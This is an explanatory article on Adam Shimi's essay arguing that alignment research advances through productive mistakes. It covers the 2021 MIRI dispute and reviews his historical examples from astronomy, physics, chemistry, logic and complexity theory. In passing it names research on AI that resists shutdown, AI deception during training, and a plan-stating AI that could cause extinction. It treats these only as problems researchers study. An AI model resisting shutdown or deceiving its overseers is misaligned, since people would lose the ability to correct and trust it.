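# Adam Shimi's "Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers": An Essay on How Alignment Research Advances

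## Background: the dispute over MIRI's standards before the essay

Adam Shimi, then at the London company Conjecture, published the short essay "Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers" on 9 April 2022. He argues that research on AI alignment advances through partly wrong ideas that other researchers correct and reuse. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Five months earlier, Shimi had been on one side of a heated public exchange about how harshly to judge alignment research, and the disagreement was still unresolved in April.

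Two labels recur in that exchange. Conceptual alignment researchers try to state the problem and candidate solutions clearly, mostly through argument and mathematics. Prosaic alignment researchers assume that people will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning. The categories overlap. Paul Christiano, who coined the term "prosaic", does much of his work through argument and is looking for methods that would still work for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Much of the discussion takes place on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts, and on LessWrong, an older, broader site connected to it.

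The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is older than most of the alignment field. It set out to address the danger of an "intelligence explosion", which Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) summarizes as a few key insights quickly leading to computers so much smarter than people that their decisions determine almost the whole future. For years MIRI published mostly mathematical work. Its researchers studied decision theory, logic and how an ideal reasoner would think and choose, hoping to learn from the ideal case how a real artificial general intelligence (AGI) would behave and how to align it. In 2017 MIRI announced that it was moving a large share of its resources to new research, most of which it did not publish.

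### Yudkowsky's verdict on the field

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky opened a chat room to invited guests, nearly all of whom wrote anonymously. MIRI (2021) published a lightly edited transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. The first substantial question was how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He answered that he did not know and that the situation looked "incredibly grim". According to MIRI's summary, he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising research ideas of his own that were likely to change that.

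Later in the chat, a guest asked how he felt about the safety community and its recent growth, and he answered, "Very grim." He wrote that almost everybody was "bouncing off the real hard problems at the center" and doing work that would predictably be useless for superintelligent systems and that taught him nothing he could not have said before reading the paper. He attributed this partly to people's preference for projects that they know will succeed and yield a publication, which he said excludes real research from the start.

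Yudkowsky then made exceptions. He thought Christiano was trying to have foundational ideas, and that although they were all wrong, with ten more of him "something might go right". He thought Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late". He credited Stuart Armstrong with good work formalising the shutdown problem, which is how to get a capable AI to let people switch it off. He also said people at MIRI had occasionally come up with useful notions, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilization, in which an AI picks at random among its better options instead of taking the best one. He saw the rest of the field as "a vast desert full of work" that seemed to him "to be mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

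Yudkowsky's judgement was harsh, and he added that more money did not obviously help, since it bought more low-quality work. But his claim was narrower than the version that soon circulated. He wrote "mostly", he criticized the work rather than the people doing it, and "predictable" can describe a sound paper whose result did not surprise him.

One guest immediately objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he did not doubt the power of solving small problems "over decades", but suspected that the guest expected more time and an easier problem than he did. He predicted that researchers would end up facing a lethal and inscrutable model, having written many papers about small problems that had never led to anything larger. By this reasoning, an incremental result's value depends on how long others have to build on it.

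### Shimi's complaints

Shimi responded in the comments under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He called his comment a rant and said he could overcome what he saw as a "taboo on criticizing MIRI" only when he was annoyed enough. He later added a note at the top conceding that the comment "fails on a lot of points". He made two recurring complaints in the comment and his follow-ups.

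One of Shimi's criticisms was that if Yudkowsky saw flaws in everybody's approach, dismissing the whole field at once didn't help anyone fix theirs. Shimi called this "a massive missed opportunity". Newcomers who started with Yudkowsky's opinions came away thinking that no one was doing valuable work, and machine learning researchers had found the attitude repellent for years. Shimi also reported that several people had written to him privately because they felt that MIRI's circle had dismissed results that surprised everyone else, including the researchers who produced them.

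His other complaint was about MIRI's record. He doubted that studying optimal reasoning was a good route to alignment. Even if it was, he wrote, it had not led to accomplishments big enough to justify contempt for anyone who worked differently. He also thought its prestige did real damage. He had mentored three people who cared about alignment and could think well about it, but who believed they had to learn advanced mathematics before they could do anything relevant, and he had to talk them out of it. He found this especially sad because he considered the informal, philosophical writing of Yudkowsky and early MIRI their biggest contribution. Three cases from one mentor show that some capable people believed they needed advanced mathematics first, but not how common that belief was.

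Ben Pace, of the LessWrong team, asked Shimi to make a positive case for how prosaic work would lead to success. Shimi thought the question applied a double standard. Posts proposing prosaic methods generally came with such an explanation. In his view, if Yudkowsky and MIRI wanted to argue that everyone was doomed, they bore the burden of explaining why none of the existing work could ever lead to alignment, and it is very hard to prove that nobody will solve a problem. He remarked that people on the forum accepted this reasoning when the claim was that AGI is impossible.

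He nevertheless named five lines of work that excited him:

- John Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks learn much the same abstractions as people do;
- work by people at EleutherAI, an open research group, on language models as simulators of processes;
- Evan Hubinger's search for properties that developers could check during training to avoid deception;
- Armstrong's work on "model splintering", the breakdown of an AI's concepts in situations unlike those it learned from;
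- Christiano's attempt to make question-answering systems report useful information instead of what people expect to hear.

On the burden of proof, Wentworth pointed to the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that Yudkowsky had spent several years writing. Wentworth thought they already contained the habits of thought behind Yudkowsky's pessimism, such as the warning that one cannot plan around a gap in one's own understanding. Shimi had read them and remembered a defence of the alignment problem but no critique of prosaic methods, and Wentworth agreed that they contained no such critique. Shimi's point therefore partly holds, because explaining a general outlook is not the same as assessing a particular proposal. Other commenters disputed Shimi's premise. They read Yudkowsky as holding that prosaic alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time, which is a weaker claim than that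 it was impossible and needs a weaker proof.

A commenter, Vaniver, raised a different objection, using the example of a bridge to the moon. Someone asking how to move the project forward might develop stronger metals and build a taller tower. The project would still fail, because the moon moves relative to the earth and no single rigid object can join them. Shimi replied that moving forward, as he meant it, included looking for problems a current proposal might have and working out how to check them. He expected that approach to find the flaws in the bridge.

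### Bensinger's reply and Shimi's apology

Rob Bensinger, who edited and posted *2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series of debates that followed the transcript, gave the fullest answer from MIRI's side. He thanked Shimi for naming specific work and went through the examples. Yudkowsky had liked Wentworth's post enough to ask for a mention in MIRI's newsletter. He had also singled out Christiano and Armstrong, among others, for praise, and MIRI was still helping to fund Armstrong's research. Hubinger worked at MIRI. Bensinger suggested that the two sides might not differ much about which work was relatively good.

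They differed about how good it was in absolute terms. As Bensinger understood Yudkowsky, no one, including MIRI, had made much progress relative to the size of the challenge. Shimi kept treating the verdict as a status contest between decision theory and machine learning, which Bensinger saw as haggling over the exact ordering of "the wildly-insufficient things".

Bensinger also accused Shimi of misstating what others had said. He said that Yudkowsky had not called everyone else a faker, and that MIRI did not disdain experiments, since it had mainly been doing experimental work for four years. Bensinger thought the objection to current research was that people put external pressure on black boxes instead of opening them, which was why Yudkowsky had praised Olah, who worked on deep learning and not decision theory. Bensinger defended people's right to be rude about a field if that was their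 honest view ("smack-talking the field is fine"), and equally the right to push back. He agreed that many people deferred too much to community leaders, and thought the solution was to argue more about the substance and less about whether anyone was entitled to say such things.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought Bensinger had lost sight of how MIRI looked from outside. As he saw it, MIRI's public output centred on decision theory and logic. Its machine learning agenda had lost priority, and the people working on it had left. Outsiders could otherwise see only a secret project involving Haskell programmers and a few approving remarks about other people's experiments. Shah did not particularly agree with Shimi, but was not surprised that someone could honestly believe what Shimi had written. Bensinger partly agreed. He concluded that there was more genuine disagreement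 about MIRI, and less hyperbole, than he had assumed, and apologised to Shimi for jumping to conclusions.

After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, Shimi posted an apology in which he called his comments needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable. He said he had misread Yudkowsky's sentence as an accusation that researchers were knowingly faking. His attack on MIRI's research had mostly been a way to vent his frustration about newcomers, and had little to do with that sentence. He wanted MIRI to explain its views more, but his tone had made it harder for MIRI to do so, and he should have asked the reasons for the verdict instead. He did not withdraw everything, and wrote that there were still underlying issues that mattered a lot to him. One commenter later objected to the apology as "an unhealthy obeisance", arguing that Yudkowsky's own writing often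 serves to lower the status of those who disagree with him.

Earlier in the thread, Shimi had made a concession more directly relevant to the essay. He wrote that Pace and Bensinger had got him to consider what the field's story of success was, whereas before he had asked only whether the field was making progress and creating valuable knowledge.

### Three things "MIRI-style rigor" can mean

Much of the confusion came from conflating standards that a person can hold separately. "MIRI-style rigor" can mean preferring formal mathematics to experiments and informal argument, demanding that a plan address the hardest part of the problem, or refusing to count partial work as progress.

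Shimi's most explicit target was the preference for mathematics, but of his targets it fits Yudkowsky's stated position in 2021 least well. Olah's work is experimental, and Yudkowsky also showed some interest in Redwood Research, a new organisation set up to run alignment experiments. He later wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he was not asking for "provable" alignment. However, Shimi's own mentoring and Shah's account support the complaint as a description of what newcomers absorbed from MIRI's publications.

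Shimi accepted the demand to face the hard part, including problems that appear only in more powerful systems, and argued that Christiano and Hubinger were doing so while anchoring their thinking in current technology. Yudkowsky stated this demand most clearly in a debate with Shah that same November, published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). He argued that optimists describe their plans so abstractly that they can imagine an AI powerful enough to change the world when someone asks about its power, and as harmless as a hint to a mathematician when someone asks about its safety. Once the plan is spelled out, he argued, the two properties are no longer compatible.

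Shimi also objected to the refusal to credit partial work. He expected to agree with Yudkowsky about many of the flaws in existing proposals, but he could not follow the step from flaws in all current ideas to the conclusion that everyone was doomed. Shah made the case more precisely in the emails that open "Shah and Yudkowsky". He argued that many approaches raise the level of intelligence an AI needs before misalignment leads to extinction, even though they do not solve alignment. For example, an AI that only states plans could cause extinction only by devising a plan so complicated that the people carrying it out fail to see where it leads. Shah thought there was a non-trivial chance that such measures would hold until AI was capable enough to help end the danger. Yudkowsky replied that work strong enough to save the world is dangerous whatever form it takes, so asking for a safely weak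 system to do it is like asking for "nonwet water".

They disagree about how hard the problem is and how it changes as AI grows more capable. Yudkowsky's reply to the guest in September shows that he did not dismiss all small steps as worthless. Someone who shares his estimates of the difficulty and the time left has much more reason to discount partial results heavily than someone who expects an easier problem.

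### Spring 2022

MIRI spent the winter publishing the debates that Bensinger had promised as a sequel, and ended the series around the start of March 2022 with an open discussion on LessWrong. That same month, Conjecture (2022) began work with three founders and five early employees. Besides its teams studying neural networks, it had an epistemology team, led by Shimi, that studied how alignment research produces knowledge and why alignment is hard. The company had short timelines, meaning it expected AI that matches or exceeds human ability to arrive soon, and it thought it had to advance significantly faster than traditional science.

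At the beginning of April Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", an April Fools' post that he meant seriously. *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* calls it "April-Fools-only-serious". He had already used its central expression in the September chat, when he told his guests that he saw no way out through hard work alone and that the best course was to prepare for some unknown miracle, which in practice probably meant "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". By the mainline he meant the future he expected, and he thought people who acted well in it would be better placed to use a miracle if one came. By 3 April a reader discussing the new post had linked it to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the open thread that had ended the winter's debates. Shimi's essay appeared six days later, though the timing alone does not make it a reply.

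## What the essay argues and whether its history holds up

Shimi (2022) opens *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* by admitting that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal. He still thinks the field is making progress, and he spends the essay explaining how both can be true.

Shimi's explanation is that researchers in any field very rarely solve a big scientific problem with a single idea that is clearly adequate from the start. Usually many researchers propose ideas that turn out to be partly right, and others correct those ideas, adapt them or keep only one small piece. A proposal can therefore fail as a solution and still be worth working on, if it contains or reveals something that later work uses. Shimi calls such a proposal a productive mistake.

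Shimi took the expression from the mathematician Goro Shimura's 1989 memoir of his friend Yutaka Taniyama. Shimura wrote that Taniyama was by no means sloppy but had a gift for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". In 1955, for example, Taniyama proposed a slightly wrong version of their best-known idea, a link between elliptic curves (a family of cubic equations) and modular forms (highly symmetric functions). Shimura helped to correct it, and in the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved enough of the corrected conjecture to establish Fermat's Last Theorem. But Shimura, who envied his friend's gift and tried to imitate it, found good mistakes hard to make, which fits less well with Shimi's advice to make as many productive mistakes as possible.

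Shimi's other model is the investor Paul Graham, who observed in 2015 that nearly all the most successful startups looked lame when they launched. Microsoft began with a version of the Basic programming language for the Altair, an early hobbyists' computer. So when Graham hears an idea that sounds lame, he asks what it might grow into, as Altair Basic grew into Microsoft. He considers it his own job to answer, and admits that sometimes he can't. Shimi looks at seven alignment research programmes in the same spirit. For each, he lists his doubts and then what he thinks the work offers. He expects researchers to redirect or abandon many of the programmes.

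### Hidden evidence, variety and time

Shimi's advice about people rests on what he calls "hidden bits of evidence", meaning information about a problem that is available but that nobody has yet extracted. His example is Albert Einstein, whom he considers a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré and most others who had tried to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism. In Shimi's telling, Einstein succeeded because he was unusually good at seeing what known physics implied. Better mathematicians then developed the theory.

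Shimi concludes that looking for ever smarter people misses the point, because each angle on a problem tends to yield less new evidence the longer people work from it. A researcher with a different angle may therefore add more than a second copy of the best researcher. He thinks people overlook this when they ask which alignment researcher they would like ten copies of. Yudkowsky had judged Christiano by much the same measure in 2021. Shimi wants a field to try odd analogies and iterate on them, and he accepts that most of the results will be garbage.

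Shimi works with a deadline of 5 to 15 years and concedes that fundamental science has historically taken far longer. He sees this as a reason to speed science up, not to despair or wait for an approach that obviously convinces everyone. He proposes to do this by studying what held earlier researchers back and how they uncovered hidden evidence.

Shimi never names MIRI in the essay or argues against mathematics. He praises Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can reason when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly, partly because he expects its powerful mathematics to lead to progress. He also credits Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking with making subtle points easier to see.

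Shimi stresses that all these researchers understand the basic arguments for why alignment is hard, including the orthogonality thesis (a very intelligent system could have almost any goal), instrumental convergence (systems with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as power) and the fragility of value (a small error in specifying what people value could lose most of what matters). He hopes for mistakes only from people who already know the standard ways to fail.

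### Copernicus: a wrong theory that Kepler repaired

Shimi supports his general claim with a handful of historical examples, most a clause long. They fall into several kinds, each giving a different reason to tolerate imperfect work.

Shimi's first historical example is that Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy initially predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. Other writers have said the same, including the economist N. Gregory Mankiw in 1990. But the figures suggest that the two systems were about equally accurate.

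Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared sixteenth-century tables of planetary positions with modern calculations of the actual positions. Johannes Stoeffler's tables used Ptolemy's theory, and Johannes Stadius's used Copernicus's numbers. The errors reached about the same size in both traditions. For Mars, they were sometimes as large as 5 degrees in the Ptolemaic tables, about ten times the width of the full moon, and the Copernican error was still nearly 5 degrees in 1625. Copernicus's system wasn't simpler in its details either. Gingerich counted 18 circles for longitude (position along the zodiac) in Copernicus's system and 15 in Ptolemy's.

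The similarity has a geometrical cause. Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* explains that the two systems are so nearly equivalent that moving the centre to the Sun does not by itself make predictions more accurate. Accuracy also depended on how the model was tuned. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (Rushkin, 2015) showed that Ptolemy could have improved his model substantially by changing the ratio of two small offsets from 1:1 to 5:3, which might have delayed the model's rejection.

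The astronomer Tycho Brahe tested both systems against his own observations between 1564 and 1601. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the results from his notebooks:

| Tycho's comparisons | Total | Copernicus closer | Ptolemy closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | 301 | 172 | 122 | 7 |
| Latitude | 198 | 76 | 118 | 4 |

Copernicus did best on the longitude of Mars, where he was closer in 51 of 59 comparisons, while Ptolemy was closer in 54 of 73 for the Sun. On Saturn's longitude, Copernicus's median margin was about 2 degrees when he was closer, compared with 3 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) for Ptolemy when he was closer. *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* concludes that observation alone gave astronomers sufficient reason to prefer Copernicus. That seems too strong, since Tycho often made his comparisons on successive nights, and a table that is wrong one night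 will usually be wrong the next. The notebooks still count against Shimi's wording.

His argument can still hold after the correction, because it requires only that the better idea was not clearly more accurate at first, which is true. Tycho devised a third system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. According to Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus*, it fitted the available data better than Copernicus's system did.

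Copernicus's scheme did have a tighter structure than Ptolemy's. It fixes the relative sizes of all the orbits, whereas in Ptolemy's an astronomer could scale each planet's orbit separately. Gingerich emphasises that this structure came from insight and not from new observations, which makes it a good example of a hidden bit of evidence. Historians disagree about whether it gave anyone at the time a good enough reason to believe the theory. Many hold that the early Copernicans were right by luck. Crupi (2025), in *Proofs and Research Programmes*, defends the minority view that known facts already favoured Copernicus, because evidence supports a theory more when it follows from the theory's core than when astronomers have to add special assumptions to accommodate it.

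Johannes Kepler made the theory accurate by replacing Copernicus's circles with ellipses, which required Tycho's new data. In *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy*, Kuhn wrote that Tycho's planetary positions were off by about 4 arcminutes, making them more than twice as accurate as the best ancient ones. He also argued that no theory could have reconciled the data Copernicus used. So correcting the theory took better measurements as well as a better reading of what people already knew.

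### Einstein: results that outlived the ether

Shimi says that Einstein built on failed attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism, among them the hypothesis of ether drag. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through a medium, the ether. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel proposed that a moving transparent body carries some of the ether along with it. If water with refractive index n flows at speed v in the direction of the light, and c is the speed of light in empty space, his theory gives the light a speed of

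c/n + v(1 − 1/n²).

Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed the prediction in 1851. Einstein's relativity has no use for the ether, but it contains a new rule for combining speeds, which gives

(c/n + v) / (1 + v/(cn)).

Water flows far more slowly than light travels, so terms in v² are negligible and this reduces to Fresnel's expression, as Max von Laue pointed out in 1907. Fresnel's formula was almost exactly right, although his explanation of it was wrong.

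Einstein later named Fizeau's result as one of the observations that had influenced him most. He also took from the ether theorists Hendrik Lorentz's form of Maxwell's equations and the repeated failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. He dropped the ether itself and extended the principle of relativity from mechanics, where Galileo had applied it, to light. This example supports Shimi well. It differs from Copernicus's case because Kepler kept the central claim of the theory he repaired, while Einstein discarded the central claim of the ether theorists.

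### Chemistry: partial methods that worked together

Shimi's chemical examples are the formulas of molecules and the theory of ions. Chemists in the early nineteenth century knew that water contains hydrogen and oxygen in a ratio of 1 to 8 by weight, but not how many atoms of each combine. An oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if the formula is HO, and 16 times as much if it is H₂O. Chemists therefore could not work out either the formula or the atomic weights without already knowing the other. John Dalton, who founded chemical atomic theory, got around this problem in 1808 by assuming the simplest combination, HO.

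Amedeo Avogadro soon had the right answer, but few chemists accepted it, for reasons Chang (2012) explains in *Water*. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, which suggests H₂O if equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles. But the reaction yields two volumes of steam, so each oxygen particle must split in half. Avogadro therefore supposed that the particles of both gases were pairs of atoms. His colleagues found this arbitrary, and those who thought that opposite electric charges held atoms together could not see why two atoms with the same charge would stay joined.

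Chang describes five systems of atomic chemistry that coexisted for decades. Each had a different focus: measuring combining weights, explaining reactions by electric charge, comparing gas volumes, classifying compounds by what could replace what, or working out the geometry of molecules. Chemists wrote water as HO, H₂O or H₄O₂, depending on the system.

Chemists agreed on H₂O only in the 1860s. Chang's chapter *HO or H2O?* gives more weight to the chemists who learned to count atoms by substitution than to Stanislao Cannizzaro, who revived Avogadro's ideas and usually gets credit for the agreement. Alexander Williamson applied substitution to water. Replacing one of water's hydrogens with an ethyl group (two carbons and five hydrogens) gives ordinary alcohol, and replacing the other as well gives ether. Two separate replacements imply two hydrogen atoms. Chang found that chemists had to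 fit many such clues together, some from organic compounds that seemed to have little to do with water.

Shimi's description of the formulas fits Chang's account closely. Schummer (2013), reviewing Chang's book, thought the division into five distinct systems was exaggerated but found the case for fruitful competition convincing.

Ionic theory fits his description a little less neatly. After Alessandro Volta's battery appeared in 1800, chemists could split water with electricity, but hydrogen emerged at one electrode and oxygen at the other, some distance away. This was hard to explain if each molecule was breaking in two. Theodor Grotthuss proposed a chain of molecules swapping partners across the gap, and Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded that water was an element after all. In Chang's view, no solution was convincing until Svante Arrhenius argued in the 1880s that water already contains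 free charged particles, which the electrodes collect.

Up to that point, the story is about rivals failing at the same puzzle. In 1887, Arrhenius combined two lines of evidence. He estimated how far dissolved substances break up into ions, first from electrical conductivity and then from freezing points, and the estimates broadly agreed.

His professor, Per Cleve, had dismissed the idea when he first heard it. Cleve later explained that chemists produce many theories and nearly all of them soon disappear, so he had expected this one to as well. That was a reasonable expectation for an unknown theory, and it shows how hard it was to pick out the productive idea in advance.

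### Tycho and Hilbert: failed projects with by-products

Some of the best data Kepler used came from a failed project. Tycho had observed Mars intensively, hoping to measure its distance and so decide between Ptolemy and Copernicus. According to APS's *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse*, the project could not have succeeded, because the solar system was 20 times larger than anyone imagined.

Shimi's own example of this kind is computer science, which he says emerged from "the arid debate over the foundations of mathematics". Paradoxes in set theory had left mathematicians arguing over which methods of proof to trust. David Hilbert wanted to settle the argument by writing mathematics as a formal system and proving, by elementary means, that the system could never produce a contradiction. He also asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement in a basic language of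 logic is provable.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the first plan could not work. He proved that any consistent formal system whose axioms can be listed mechanically, and which includes enough arithmetic, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and cannot prove its own consistency. Alan Turing ruled out the second plan in his 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers". Proving that no procedure exists, unlike finding one, requires an exact definition of a procedure. Turing based his definition on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules.

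Turing proved that no such machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a particular symbol. He then showed how to write a logical formula that is provable exactly when a given machine prints that symbol. A procedure for deciding whether any formula is provable would therefore also decide whether any machine prints the symbol, which he had just proved impossible. Alonzo Church had reached the same negative answer slightly earlier by a different method. But Turing's paper also described a universal machine, which can read the description of any other machine and imitate it, and this became the basic theoretical model of a programmable computer.

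The example holds for the theory of computation, though engineers also contributed a good deal to computer science as a whole. Calling the debate "arid" understates its value, because Turing got so much out of Hilbert's question thanks to the precision Hilbert had given it. Hilbert never got what he wanted, since the useful product of his programme was an answer to a different question.

### Complexity theory: proving that a method cannot work

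Shimi's last example is that complexity theorists have made more progress by studying why their problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. Their main problem is P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. Deciding whether a large sudoku has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is easy to check even if it is hard to find. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

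P versus NP is still open in December 2026. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, following the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of 23 November, describes it as unsolved. Five days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of secret results in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but treated a solution of P versus NP as hypothetical.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay explained why the obvious methods had failed. They imagined giving every computer an oracle, a device that instantly answers whether a string of symbols belongs to some fixed set. Many proofs in the field have one machine simulate another step by step. Such proofs still hold when both machines have the same oracle, a property theorists call relativizing. Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal NP and another that makes them differ, so a proof that relativizes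 cannot settle whether P equals NP.

The first case uses an oracle that solves the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A machine searching for an NP proof can try the candidates one after another, reusing the same memory, and can also compute the oracle's answers within polynomial memory. So every NP problem, even with the oracle's help, needs only polynomial memory. An ordinary polynomial-time machine can then solve it by querying the oracle, so P equals NP with this oracle.

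The second oracle takes more construction. Call its set B, and ask, for each length n, whether B contains any string of n binary digits. This problem is in NP, because one such string proves a "yes" and a single question to the oracle checks it. Baker, Gill and Solovay built B in stages so that every polynomial-time machine gets the answer wrong for some n:

1. Take the next machine on a list of all polynomial-time machines. Choose n larger than the length of any string that earlier stages involved, and large enough that the machine has no time to ask about all 2ⁿ strings of length n.
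2. Run the machine, and answer "no" whenever it asks whether a string of length n is in B.
3. If the machine concludes that B contains a string of length n, put none in. If it concludes that B contains none, add one that it never asked about.

For instance, a machine limited to n² steps can make at most 400 queries when n is 20, but there are 1,048,576 strings of length 20. B is constructed so that whatever answer the machine gives is wrong. No polynomial-time machine solves the problem, so P and NP differ with this oracle.

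A relativizing proof that P equals NP would also hold with the second oracle, where the two differ, so no such proof can exist. The first oracle, where they are equal, likewise rules out a relativizing proof that they differ. Any proof that settles the question must therefore use some fact about computation that can fail when an oracle is added.

This is known as the relativization barrier. It leaves open whether the problem can be solved, and theorists learned from it what kind of method to look for. Around 1990 several of them found one, which turns logical formulas into polynomials. They used it to prove that a questioner with limited time can check the answer to any problem solvable in polynomial memory by interrogating an all-powerful but untrusted prover, a result that no relativizing proof could have established.

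Theorists have since found further barriers. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, lists one from 1994, which applies to most known ways of proving that small circuits cannot solve a problem, and one from 2008, which also covers the polynomial technique. It quotes the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who said in June 2026 that nobody has a viable approach to P versus NP.

Shimi's claim is fair if progress includes knowing which methods cannot work, although hardly anyone in the field was waiting for a clean solution. His slogan fits the example badly, because Baker, Gill and Solovay proved a correct theorem about other people's methods and made no mistake themselves. Near the start of the essay, Shimi mentions "studying the structure of the problem" as an alternative to building on unpromising ideas, but he then counts both as productive mistakes.

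## Objections to the essay and the replies to them

One commenter on Shimi's essay mostly agreed with it but doubted that researchers should aim for variety. The commenter argued that if alignment goes well, the field will probably have tried many approaches, but that doesn't mean pushing for more approaches makes success more likely. The commenter preferred that many people think about the problem in a principled way and that variety result from this. People who aim for variety directly may abandon principled thinking too early, as the commenter admitted to sometimes doing.

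The warning applies more to individuals than to the field. The same commenter wanted places that support new approaches, because working on existing ideas is much easier. Shimi doesn't separate what the field needs from what individuals should do. He argues that the field needs variety, and then encourages individual readers to come up with "new weird takes".

### Telling useful mistakes from garbage

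Shimi wrote that many brilliant ideas in the history of science looked like garbage at first. A commenter replied that many bad ideas had looked like garbage too.

Looking bad can count heavily against an idea even if most great ideas looked bad at first. Suppose there have been 100 great ideas, and 80 of them looked bad at first. If 10,000 ideas looked bad in total, a bad-looking idea would have a 0.8% chance of being great. If 500 ideas looked good, including the other 20 great ones, a good-looking idea would have a 4% chance.

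A weaker form of Shimi's advice still holds. In this example, a field that pursued only good-looking ideas would lose 80 of the 100 great ones, so it needs a low-effort way to sort the bad-looking ideas. A test that kept 60 of the 80 great ideas and a tenth of the other 9,920 bad-looking ideas would leave 1,052, of which 5.7% would be great, a higher rate than among the good-looking ideas.

Commenters wanted a way to tell which ideas that look like garbage are worth pursuing. They asked whether the great ideas that once looked that way had anything recognisable in common at the time, or came from recognisable processes or environments. One reply proposed that an idea should at least come with a plausible story about how it reduces the risk, which would rule out work such as marketing Oreos. Shimi's own requirement is that researchers understand the standard reasons why alignment is hard.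 A commenter pointed out that this helps identify who should generate ideas, but not which ideas they should pursue. The commenter thought that aiming for a full solution was wrong, and so was aiming for wacky long shots. Nobody in the thread proposed a better target, and the essay doesn't contain one.

The lack of a test is a particular problem for conceptual work. In *All of Joe Carlsmith's Comments + Replies*, Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it, rather than by the kind of thinking it takes. When researchers can neither run an experiment nor check a proof, they have to rely on judgement, and they may disagree for years.

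### Solving this problem and not another

Another commenter pointed out that an idea that looks like garbage can end up solving an important problem other than the one its inventor was working on. Alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem, and the commenter expected this to require different methods from those that work when any discovery will do.

Shimi's examples give mixed evidence that productive mistakes lead researchers to solve the problem they chose. Astronomers eventually predicted the planets' motions accurately, and chemists found the formula of water, but Hilbert's programme led to the theory of computation without giving Hilbert the proof he wanted. The successful cases also leave out problems that researchers never solved despite many interesting mistakes, so they can show that productive mistakes are common on the way to a solution, but not how often they lead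 to one.

### What if alignment is impossible?

Another comment objected that Shimi had assumed the problem has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that some problems have none, such as finding a general formula, built from arithmetic and roots, that solves every fifth-degree equation. The commenter thought that a community which assumes success is misallocating its effort, and that at least "a few oddballs" should try to prove alignment impossible. Someone else replied that nobody had such a proof against the approaches Shimi had listed. The critic then apologised for a vague and disagreeable first comment, and reported that Shimi was very open to exploring impossibility arguments and had sent a classic paper on such proofs in distributed computing.

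Researchers can respond to an impossibility proof by changing its assumptions, as they did in distributed computing. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that when messages between computers can take any length of time to arrive, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the computers will agree on a value if even one of them might crash. The others can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* concludes that "we need to change the model". Brooker (2014) recounts that researchers then asked how little they could change. Michael Ben-Or let the computers make random choices when they were stuck, which allows them to reach agreement with probability 1, but with no guaranteed deadline.

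Shimi expected much the same in alignment. He wrote that when theorists prove a precise version of a problem impossible, it often just means that they need to reframe it. But if an impossibility proof covered every AI far more capable than the people controlling it, researchers might have to give up the assumption that anyone should build one.

Remmelt, the programme coordinator of AI Safety Camp, has asked whether controlling self-sufficient learning machinery might be an unsolvable problem, drawing on Forrest Landry's arguments about the limits of error correction. Proponents of this kind of argument have said their main bottleneck is writing it in language that safety researchers can follow without much preparation, and until they do, others have little to check.

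The wording of any such theorem would also matter. In another discussion, a reader hoped for a proof that almost all AGIs are unsafe, just as almost all real numbers are irrational. But although a real number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, anyone can deliberately choose a rational one, such as 1/2. Similarly, a theorem about almost all AGIs would rule out getting a safe one by luck, but not building one on purpose.

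The critic was right that Shimi's case for variety should include people looking for impossibility proofs, and Shimi agreed. The objection adds to the essay more than it refutes it.

### Ngo's test for a breakthrough

On 25 April 2022, Richard Ngo proposed a stricter way to judge research. He argued that researchers who make an important breakthrough on a hard scientific problem should be able to explain the key insight in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners need not believe that it solves the problem, but they should readily agree that it would be a big insight if true. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration meets this standard easily. Ngo thought Turing machines might be the best counterexample, because someone who had just heard the construction could reasonably wonder whether it was only a complicated mess.

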